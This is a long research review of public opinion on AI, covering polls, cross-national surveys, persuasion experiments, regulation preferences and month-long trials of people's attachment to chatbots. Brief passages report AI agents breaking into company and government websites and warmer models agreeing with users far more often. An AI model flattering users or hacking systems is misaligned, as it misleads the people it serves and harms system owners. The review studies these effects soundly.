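A campaigner could accurately quote the 55%, and an AI company the 30%. Different questions in the same poll can also give both impressions. In an NBC News poll of voters from early 2026, 57% thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits, but only 46% had a negative view of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026).

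Asking people to agree or disagree with separate statements gives a different picture again, because they can agree with opposing statements. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 52% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. More people also thought this use of AI would make life better for the average person (45%) than worse (35%), though the mention of science may partly explain that favourable result.

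Even when a question's wording stays the same, respondents can come to understand it differently. In February 2026, 29% of Americans told Pew that chatbots were the first type of AI that came to mind. Few could have given that answer in 2021, when Pew introduced its question by mentioning speech and picture recognition. Part of the jump in 2023 may therefore reflect opinions of a new product rather than changed opinions of older ones.

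### The polls of autumn 2026

Three national polls followed a summer in which AI agents broke into company and government websites. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using models to harm others. Respondents wanted AI to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. More wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it.

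Most of CBS's respondents also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. A government could hardly satisfy both wishes for long unless China slowed down too. The AP-NORC poll, which the Associated Press ran with the research organisation NORC a week later, gives some idea of how people would rank them. The Associated Press reported that about 8 in 10 respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

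The AP-NORC poll also found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives the figure as 76% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans, and as 70% for people under 30 and 60% for those aged 60 and over. The total is well supported, since YouGov (2026) found 65% in a poll with The Economist in early June. The gaps between groups are less certain, because YouGov found 71% for Democrats and 66% for Republicans, and younger adults in its poll were slightly more likely than older ones to think the pace was about right.

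Republicans may have been influenced by President Trump, who called warnings about AI a "hoax" in September, between the two polls. But the polls also used different samples and wording. CBS's September poll found that views of AI did not closely follow age or party. Pollsters also report different results on young people's expectations about jobs. Quinnipiac's March poll found the youngest adults the most likely to expect AI to reduce job opportunities, at 81%, while CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses.

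In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, people were more negative about AI's effect on society than on themselves, and polls with other wordings show the same gap. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports that 50% of voters called AI good in day-to-day life but only 37% called it good for society.

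One explanation is that AI could eliminate some jobs while most workers keep theirs. Quinnipiac found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. Both views could be right if, for example, AI removed a tenth of all jobs. People also know first-hand how AI affects them, but depend on the news to learn how it affects everyone else. If the gap comes mainly from the news, it should narrow as more people see AI affect their own workplace.

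The ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll also found that people expect few benefits from AI. Only 20% saw a big chance that it would make people more productive. About as many people saw a high risk of human extinction from AI (33%) as saw a big chance of it making everyday tasks easier (34%). The most widely feared outcome was AI hacking secure computer systems, which 73% called a high risk, perhaps because this had just happened.

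### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

A Swiss study covers the same months as the jump in Pew's surveys and controls better for what respondents take "AI" to mean. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. It gave everyone the same definition of AI, with examples such as Siri, self-driving cars and face recognition, and told them not to think of film robots or systems more intelligent than humans.

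Respondents then judged whether it was acceptable for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision: spotting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a medical therapy and releasing a prisoner. Averaged over the seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, while the share answering "rather not acceptable" fell from 23.4% to 22.0%. The total share objecting therefore rose by about 5 points, entirely because of the increase in "not acceptable at all" answers.

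More people also wanted humans to make such decisions without any AI involvement (26% in 2023, up from 18% in 2022). Most still preferred some combination of human and AI, although that share fell from 72% to 67%. Few wanted AI to decide alone (8% in 2022 and 7% in 2023).

Acceptance dropped significantly among women in five of the seven cases, but among men only for loans. It stayed fairly stable among people with university degrees, while less educated people became more critical, so the gap between the two groups widened.

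The researchers surveyed different people each time, so they could not track whether individuals changed their minds. They also could not separate ChatGPT's effect from that of Swiss newspapers, which wrote far more about AI in those months, or of the public warnings that prominent AI researchers issued in the spring of 2023. Still, similar changes in Switzerland and the United States make a purely American cause, such as party politics, less likely. The Swiss respondents were judging uses like decisions on loans and prisoner release, so the arrival of chatbots seems to have lowered acceptance of quite different kinds of AI.

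### Why countries differ

Americans are unusually concerned about AI. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece.

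People in China appear much more hopeful about AI than Americans. In Gallup's 37-country survey, almost everyone in China and Vietnam expected AI mostly to improve daily life, compared with little more than a third of Americans. Melbourne Business School found that people in emerging economies, including India and China, trust AI systems much more than people in advanced economies do. The two surveys measured different things, so their results are not directly comparable, but the difference runs in the same direction in both.

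A country's wealth does not seem to explain this well. People in poorer countries may expect more from a technology that offers cheap advice or teaching, but Brazil is much poorer than Australia and about equally concerned. Within the United States, richer people like AI more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if wealth itself made people wary. In the Fox News poll from April 2026, 54% of voters in households with incomes of $100,000 or more viewed AI favourably, compared with 43% of all voters.

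Experience with AI is no better an explanation. Poushter and colleagues found that people who use the internet less often are more likely to be concerned, which suggests that experience reassures people or that wary people avoid the technology. But in Gallup's survey, people in Vietnam were far more optimistic than people in the United States, even though they were about half as likely to use AI daily.

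The age of the population can't account for the American figure, even though older adults tend to be more concerned. Among Americans under 30, the least concerned US age group in Pew's 2025 survey, the figure was still 47%, well above the 25-country median.

US surveys give some reason to doubt that people worry less about AI where they trust their government to regulate it. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center. Three months later, the two parties were equally concerned about AI.

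People in China and Vietnam, both one-party states, may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, as in Kuran's account of hidden views. This might explain part of the two countries' results, though nobody knows how many points it adds. It wouldn't explain why people in most democracies in Pew's survey were less concerned than Americans.

Language and culture probably also matter. In the Swiss surveys, French speakers accepted AI less than German speakers did, even though both live under the same federal government. Acceptance among French speakers also fell significantly in the medical cases. The two groups read different newspapers and follow different neighbouring countries, and either difference could explain the gap. General optimism about science, the best predictor in the World Values Survey data, might also explain differences between countries, but the optimism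 would itself need explaining.

No single explanation fits all these results. It is also unknown whether the optimistic countries will remain optimistic. Americans and the Swiss became more negative within months of ChatGPT's release, but a single survey of China cannot show whether opinion there is changing.

### Causes, strength of feeling and behaviour

Trends can rule out some causes but rarely identify one. In CBS's September poll, people who thought AI would take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. Fear for jobs may have made them pessimistic, or people who already disliked AI may have been more willing to believe forecasts of job losses. Quinnipiac found that 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also far more likely to be excited (44% compared with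 12%). Knowledge may strengthen both feelings, or people with strong feelings may read more about AI. Panel studies are better suited to telling these explanations apart.

Many trend questions also don't measure how strongly people feel. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and only 2% called it extremely good, a much more lopsided result than the overall split of 57% to 42%. Pew's series was flat between 2023 and 2025, but in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, the share of voters extremely or very concerned rose by 7 points over roughly the same two years, to 63%.

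Combining people who are somewhat and very concerned can also make differences between the parties look smaller. In Quinnipiac's poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but 49% of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 28% of Republicans. Even "very concerned" does not measure salience, since people can tell a pollster they are very concerned and then vote based on other issues.

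People's use of AI has often grown even as their opinions of it have worsened. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, the share of Americans who expected harm from AI rose, but so did the share using it to research topics, from 37% to 51%. The share who said they had never used it fell from 33% to 27%. In both years, only about a fifth trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Many people kept using AI despite distrusting it, as they have with social media.

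The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose sharply between spring and summer 2026, while expectations of AI's effect on the country did not change. By summer, 70% of adults under 30 and 57% of those aged 65 and over opposed a new data center in their area. The survey does not show how many opponents would attend a planning meeting.

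## Studies of what changes individual opinions

Panel studies and experiments show more than national polls do about what changes a person's opinion of AI, though most of the experiments last only one session.

### Whether using AI improves opinions of it

People who use AI usually view it more favourably, but this is little evidence of the effect of using it, because people who like AI may adopt it first. For example, if trust in AI averaged 60 out of 100 among the 30% of a population who use it and 40 among everyone else, the population's average would be 46. If another 30% of the population then started using AI and nobody's trust changed, the users' average would fall to 50 while the population's stayed at 46.

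Average trust in AI among its users can fall even when using AI makes people trust it more, because new users may start with less trust. If using AI raised new users' trust from 40 to 50, the average among all users would still drop from 60 to 55, while the average across the population would rise to 49.

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) examines whether familiarity with AI is linked to support for its use. It draws on surveys of 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020, before most people had used a chatbot, about self-driving cars, surgery by machines, automated cyber defence and autonomous weapons. In 2020, people with a lot of experience and knowledge of AI supported self-driving cars about 9% more than people with little, and surgery by machines about 10% more. Familiarity made no clear difference to support for autonomous weapons. Self-reported use of AI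 accounted for most of the link. People who did better on questions about how AI works were no more supportive, perhaps because the questions were too hard.

Horowitz and colleagues also expected people to accept automation more easily if they already let someone else do the task. Among people who had never used a ride-hailing app before the pandemic, 42% supported self-driving cars, compared with over 60% of those who had. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and familiarity with AI, though ride-hailing users may also be less cautious in general. People without a driving licence were slightly more supportive than drivers, but there were only 123 of them, and the difference could be due to chance.

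The theory also holds that people resist automating what they do themselves, but the evidence for this is thinner. Many people drive, while almost everyone leaves surgery to someone else, so the theory predicts more support for surgery by machines than for self-driving cars. Horowitz and colleagues found no significant difference. They suggest this is because a driver can take back control at any moment, while a patient under anaesthetic cannot. Support for self-driving cars was also about 20% lower in the main car-making states, which may mean that some of the resistance is about jobs, though the estimate has a wide margin of error.

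Most of these people were judging machines they had never encountered. Researchers could now run a better test by surveying a city's residents before robotaxis arrive and again a year later, but such studies are hard to find.

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by running an experiment in which they decide who uses AI. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an online experiment of this kind with 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom. Those who used generative AI became more positive about it and did not feel more at risk from it. They also supported progressive social policy more than those who had not used it. Governments therefore shouldn't assume that people who come to like AI will want less protection from its economic effects.

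Longer experiments often lack a group that doesn't use AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes one in which participants talked to more or less personalised versions of a chatbot over several sessions. They rated the chatbot as more competent and useful as the sessions went on, whichever version they had. Using it may have improved their opinion of it, or they may have learned to ask it better questions. They were also judging one chatbot, not AI's effect on society. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a 28-day trial with ChatGPT changed preferences about emotional support even among people who had not chosen to use it for that purpose.

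Over a longer period, people may come to depend on AI more while feeling less strongly about it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed the same 114 people three times over more than a year. Their average score for positive attitudes to AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and for negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17, while they rated themselves as more dependent on it. Because negative attitudes fell further, a poll that measured only overall opinion might have shown a small improvement. The group was small, though, and some of the change may have come from people answering less emphatically once they knew the questionnaire.

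Panels also lose members, and those who leave may have different opinions from those who stay. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) followed museum professionals through four rounds of interviews, with 23 people in 2023 and 19 in 2026. The only two collection researchers left before the 2025 round, and one of them had strongly resisted AI. In the extreme case where the four people who left were the only resisters, the share of resisters would have fallen from 17% to zero without anyone changing their mind. Yearly interviews can also prompt those who stay to pay more attention to AI or to tell a tidy story about their own progress.

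Using AI at work doesn't seem to calm fears about jobs. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they used it at work. Workers who use AI discover both what it does badly and what it does better than they do, and the effects on their fears may cancel out. Or users may work in jobs more exposed to AI and would be even more worried if they hadn't used it.

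### Warnings about extinction, jobs and present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in two of the experiments were American, and those in the third were half American and half British. They read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

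The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third (7% and 6% of the scale's range). When participants in the third experiment answered the same question on a scale from 1 to 10, the effect was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

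The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so the objection that warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms has little support. Hoes and Gilardi measured all these beliefs in the same survey that showed the headlines and reported no follow-up, so it is unknown whether the effects lasted even a day.

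People can believe a warning without wanting to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make 1,063 Americans most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw four of the 18 messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children. Extinction did worst overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

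This method only ranks messages against one another. It does not show whether the best message would get anyone to sign a petition, or whether a message about extinction would work better than no message. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so the most popular theme may not put much pressure on legislators. Trippenbach and colleagues also want to mobilise the public themselves. They ran the test in October 2025, before AI agents broke into company and government websites, so loss of control may seem less abstract now.

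People's expectations about their own jobs may be hard to change. In a March 2024 experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, participants read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or were given no date. Even the 2026 date did little to worry them. Anil Menon, a professor who worked on the study, called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

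Information can also reassure people. The economists Arntz and Blesse gave randomly chosen people research findings on how automation was likely to affect jobs, and their concern fell. The findings shifted the policies they wanted in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed beforehand.

Few of these studies observed political action, but Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) recorded whether people signed online petitions in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found that people knew little about AI, were widely pessimistic about its effect on jobs and wanted the government to act. The study set out to explain why AI had nevertheless not become a strongly polarising issue in rich democracies.

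### A public event at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies continued largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

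The median makes the change look larger than it was. Attendees chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint, so the median could rise from 50% only by jumping to 70% or higher. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

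The study is weak evidence about the general public, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title. Even before the talk, their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of sitting in a sympathetic crowd or answering the same question twice. About half of the roughly 180 attendees did not complete both surveys. If unpersuaded attendees were more likely to skip the second one, the true change was smaller. The speaker was one of the study's two authors, and the second survey took place the same evening.

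Attendees also said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Most already agreed before the event, and it mainly strengthened their agreement. The share who agreed rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

### Human-like language and party cues

Writers often describe AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks" or "hallucinates". Critics worry that this makes people overestimate AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or the recommendation systems that choose what people see online. Some got versions with human-like wording and others got the same content without it. The wording made little or no difference to participants' views on who is responsible when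 AI causes harm, whether AI could escape human control, whether safety tests work, or whether AI is good for society.

Another 97 people read articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards they took a more negative view of its effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but the evidence on whether they became more afraid of losing control was inconclusive. The result on testing is doubtful because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. People may have answered the second set more sceptically whatever they had read. If the result is real, warnings from campaigners who want compulsory testing could also make people doubt that tests are worth having.

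People's opinions of a policy may depend more on who supports it than on how a writer describes the technology. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical American trade agreement. People supported the agreement significantly less when their own party opposed it or the other party backed it. Similar experiments on AI laws are hard to find, so this result applies to AI only by analogy. *How new issues become polarized* found that legislators from both parties supported AI regulation in its early years, including fairly controversial kinds, partly because they had no established party cues to follow.

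Voters may now be getting those cues, which would also explain the party reversal in the Rutgers surveys. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but that by May 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them, while Republicans' views had improved. But Democrats may also have been reacting to what the companies did.

Researchers should also test whether a company's position on a law changes public support for it. They could tell half of a sample that OpenAI supports a law requiring AI testing and the other half that OpenAI opposes it. Since most Americans have little confidence in AI companies, a company's support might make the law less popular.

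### Choosing between kinds of regulation

Polls often ask about one policy at a time, so people can approve of everything. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two versions of a policy, with each feature set at random. Researchers then estimate how much a feature matters by counting how often people pick the versions that have it.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to compare proposals for governing AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal was meant either to promote innovation or to ensure safety, put either the government or technology firms in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. This made eight possible proposals.

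People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. These figures include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. If the aims were assigned independently at random, half the pairs were like that, and people must have chosen safety in about 62% of the others. Preferences for government over firms, and for international over national rules, were only about a quarter as large as the 12-point gap.

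| Country | Preference for safety over innovation | Preferred authority | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Strong | Government | International |
| Germany | Strong | Government | International |
| United States | Strong | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Weaker | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | Modest | No clear preference | International |
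| China | Not statistically significant | Government | National |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about the growth that technology can bring. People in China were also among those who agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, so the Chinese result doesn't imply opposition to rules.

The results of a conjoint experiment depend on both how many people hold a preference and how much they care about it, so the 62% figure is not the share of people who prefer safety. In a group of ten, for example, six people might prefer safety to innovation but care more about having the government in charge, while the other four care only about innovation. When two proposals have different aims but the same authority, the six choose safety. When the authority differs too, they choose the government's proposal, which aims at safety only half the time. If the two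 cases are equally common, safety wins 45% of the choices, although most of the group prefers it.

The safety proposals shown to respondents also did not raise prices, delay products or carry a political party's name, so support for a real safety law could well be weaker.

Well-educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than everyone else. If legislators and their advisers come mostly from this group, that may partly explain why laws put less weight on safety than the public does.

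### Who wants to slow AI down

Perceived risk predicts support for restricting AI better than demographics do. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 Americans from summer 2023. Age, income, politics and other background facts explained only 6 to 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI development or banning its most advanced forms. Adding trust raised this to between 20 and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. Perceived risk and support for each policy were measured on seven-point scales. Among otherwise similar people, those who scored 1.6 points higher on perceived risk scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI and about 1 point higher on support for a ban.

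The link between trust and support for slowing AI depends on who is trusted. People with more trust in AI systems or AI companies were less willing to slow AI down. Bullock and colleagues report that people with more trust in government were more willing, but only when compared with people who had the same trust in companies and AI. In the raw data, the three kinds of trust tended to go together, and people with more trust in government on the researchers' main measure were no more likely to want AI slowed. A campaign to raise trust in regulators might therefore do little to build support for a slowdown if it also raised trust in the industry.

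Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government or technology firms and support for regulating AI. Their result may differ from that of Bullock and colleagues because they asked whether AI requires regulation, which someone who trusts AI companies can easily accept, whereas Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing or banning it. Both studies found that people who saw more risk wanted more restriction. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to want it regulated, so learning about AI needn't weaken support for rules.

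In June 2023, before the European Union passed its AI Act, about 90% of 1,506 Germans surveyed wanted legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) modelled the survey answers in *Understanding support for AI regulation*. Among those who strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable, 48% thought the proposed EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed that it would. Even among people who called the rules too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements. But only 23% of respondents had already heard of the rules, so many judgments of their strictness were probably first impressions.

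All these links are correlations. Fear of AI may lead people to support a ban, or people who want a ban for other reasons, such as illustrators who are losing work, may be more willing to agree that AI is dangerous.

Even if fear is the whole cause, seeing warnings once would increase support for slowing AI only slightly. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment raised belief in catastrophe by 7% of the scale. If they raised perceived risk on Bullock and colleagues' scale by the same proportion, support for slowing AI would rise by about 0.2 points out of seven. This is a rough estimate because the two studies measured risk differently.

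### Years of exposure and competing messages

People will see far more than five headlines about AI over the next few years, and the total effect depends heavily on how fast each one's effect fades. Suppose a weekly warning raises concern by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. If half the effect fades each week, concern levels off at about 0.5 points above its starting level, and almost all of that increase disappears within a month of the last warning. If only a tenth fades each week, the increase approaches 2.5 points, more than half the scale's range. An experiment that measures people once, just after they read something, can't distinguish between these cases. Hou and colleagues also leave open whether human-like language has an effect when people encounter it for years.

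Outside experiments, people hear opposing messages, many of which they choose themselves. If reassuring stories were as frequent and persuasive as warnings, their effects on average opinion would cancel out. Individual opinions would still move apart if worried people followed accounts that post about AI accidents and enthusiasts followed ones that post about new medicines. In the nanotechnology experiment, opinions split slightly in this way even though everyone read the same two paragraphs.

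Employers could help measure the effects of longer use. A company that plans to give all its offices an AI assistant could randomly choose which offices get it first, then survey staff in every office for a year or two. The offices still waiting would be the control group, although many of their staff would already be using chatbots at home.

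## Attachment to AI systems and belief in their consciousness

If a regulator withdrew a popular chatbot, the public's reaction would depend partly on how attached its users were and whether they thought it had feelings. Several trials have tracked people's feelings toward an AI over about a month of conversations.

Liking an AI, believing it is conscious and wanting it protected are separate attitudes. Someone might suspect that chatbots are conscious, meaning they have experiences such as pleasure or pain, and still find them tedious or see no need for a law protecting them.

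Estimates of how many people use AI for company depend heavily on the definition. Gottfried and colleagues found that 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship. Imagining the Digital Future's *AI Companion Poll* (2026) found that 36% of Americans under 30 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49 use AI companions, compared with 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 14% of older people. The second poll's definition must be much looser.

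### Four weeks with a warm or cold AI

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how repeated conversations with a friendly AI affect people. They recruited 2,028 British adults, matched to the census by age, gender and race, to talk with an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the end.

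All of them talked to Meta's Llama 3.1, but the researchers set its friendliness at five levels. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in those numbers that separates warm, personal replies from cold, formal ones, and added or subtracted it while the model wrote. Adding the full pattern made the model joke, talk about itself and claim to have feelings, while subtracting it made the model distant and businesslike. The other three levels were the unaltered model and versions with the pattern added or subtracted at half strength. A model that is friendly only because of a written instruction will often stop being friendly when a user asks, but this method is much harder to override.

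The researchers randomly assigned which version each person got, whether they discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations, so differences between the warm and cold groups should come from the AI's manner. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or to four weeks, so comparisons between those two groups are less reliable.

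In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell, while ratings of the cold ones rose by about as much. People never found the warm versions more helpful.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. To measure separation distress, the researchers asked participants each Friday how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Over the month, distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so they may have noticed the bond mainly because it was ending. Their sense that the AI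 understood them fell by 1.7 points a week over the month.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they compare to addiction. The most common pattern, at 45%, was to want and like the AI more. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person wanted the AI more while liking it less. These categories depend only on whether a person's scores went up or down, so even a tiny change counted.

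The half-strength friendly version was the most engaging, caused the most attachment and did most to make people want AI companionship in future, while the full-strength version put some people off. Companies' models may already be approaching the half-strength level. Kirk and colleagues had another AI rate 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that friendliness rose by about 1 point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was roughly as friendly as Llama with friendliness added at 28% of full strength.

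At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either leave at once or stay, unpaid, to say goodbye. In the four-week study, 44% said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to the AI only once, which implies that roughly 28% of the latter group said goodbye. Ordinary politeness therefore probably accounts for much of the 44%.

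People also placed the warm versions 14 points closer to "friend" than the cold versions on a scale from tool to friend. This gap appeared by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same. The average user still considered the AI more of a tool than a friend.

After four weeks, people who had talked to warm versions scored 5 points higher on belief that AI systems really are conscious, and 11 points higher on how conscious AI seemed to them. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious. Among people who had only one conversation, the gap in belief was less than 1 point and could easily be due to chance.

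This suggests that repeated conversations changed beliefs in a way that one conversation did not, but the results would look the same if each conversation had a small effect that wore off in a few days. The one-conversation group answered a month after their only talk with the AI, while the others answered just after the last of about twenty conversations.

Warmth did not measurably improve people's emotional health or reduce their loneliness. It may also have come with flattery. In a test of how readily the model agreed with users, the rate was 37% at a setting somewhat colder than any the participants used and 89% at one somewhat warmer. People may therefore have become attached partly to being agreed with.

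### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial, run at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, with apparently different results. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly gave each person text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and told them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

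The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users who spent as much time with it. The revised version reports no significant effect of any assigned condition. The earlier differences were small, at most 0.11 points on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. They also came from comparing people with equal usage, but being assigned a voice led people to talk for longer (about 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text). Voice users who talked as briefly as the average text user may therefore have been unusually uninterested in the chatbot, which would make voice look less habit-forming than it was.

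Both versions found that people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Heavy use may cause these problems, or people whose social lives are getting worse may turn to a chatbot. The trial could not show which, because participants chose how long they talked.

Other papers make the evidence from this trial look stronger than it is. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) still cites the original finding about voices. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports a 28-day trial that also had 981 participants and the same nine conditions. It seems to use the same data, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

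One reason Kirk and colleagues found effects of the AI's manner and Fang and colleagues did not is that Fang's trial had no really cold AI. Its text version was ordinary ChatGPT, and software classed 47% of that version's messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The engaging voice was therefore no warmer than the text version it was meant to surpass. Kirk's British trial was also about twice as large.

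The two trials also measured different degrees of attachment. Fang and colleagues used a scale of emotional dependence whose upper end describes something like addiction. The average score after a week was 1.45 out of 5, so most people were near the bottom, and the scale might not have detected a milder bond. The British participants only had to say whether they felt a bit sad.

A few people may also care intensely even when the average is low. The OpenAI and MIT trial used GPT-4o, which some users later campaigned to keep when OpenAI withdrew it. That would have been hard to predict from an average dependence of 1.45. If one user in a thousand is devoted to a product with hundreds of millions of users, a regulator who orders its withdrawal will face objections from a great many people.

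### Studies of people who choose AI companions

Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) report a far larger effect in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. They asked 89 people to use a chatbot for emotional and social purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used AI as usual. Attachment rose 33 percentage points more in the first group than in the second.

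This figure can't be compared directly with the British ones. The researchers measured attachment as a percentage change from its starting level, so a move from 2 to 3 on their five-point scale would be a 50% rise. They also compared emotional use with ordinary use, whereas everyone in the British four-week study talked to an AI every weekday. The suggested activities included trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot, and participants who did this for five weeks may have felt they should report some success.

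Interviews with users of Replika, a companion app, also seem to contradict the British trial. *The User-In-Context Framework* describes a study in which users' trust grew over time and they confided more in their companions, while the British participants felt less and less understood. But Replika users chose their companion, and those who were disappointed could leave. The British trial assigned participants to a month of conversations with an AI, so it included people who would have deleted the app in the first week.

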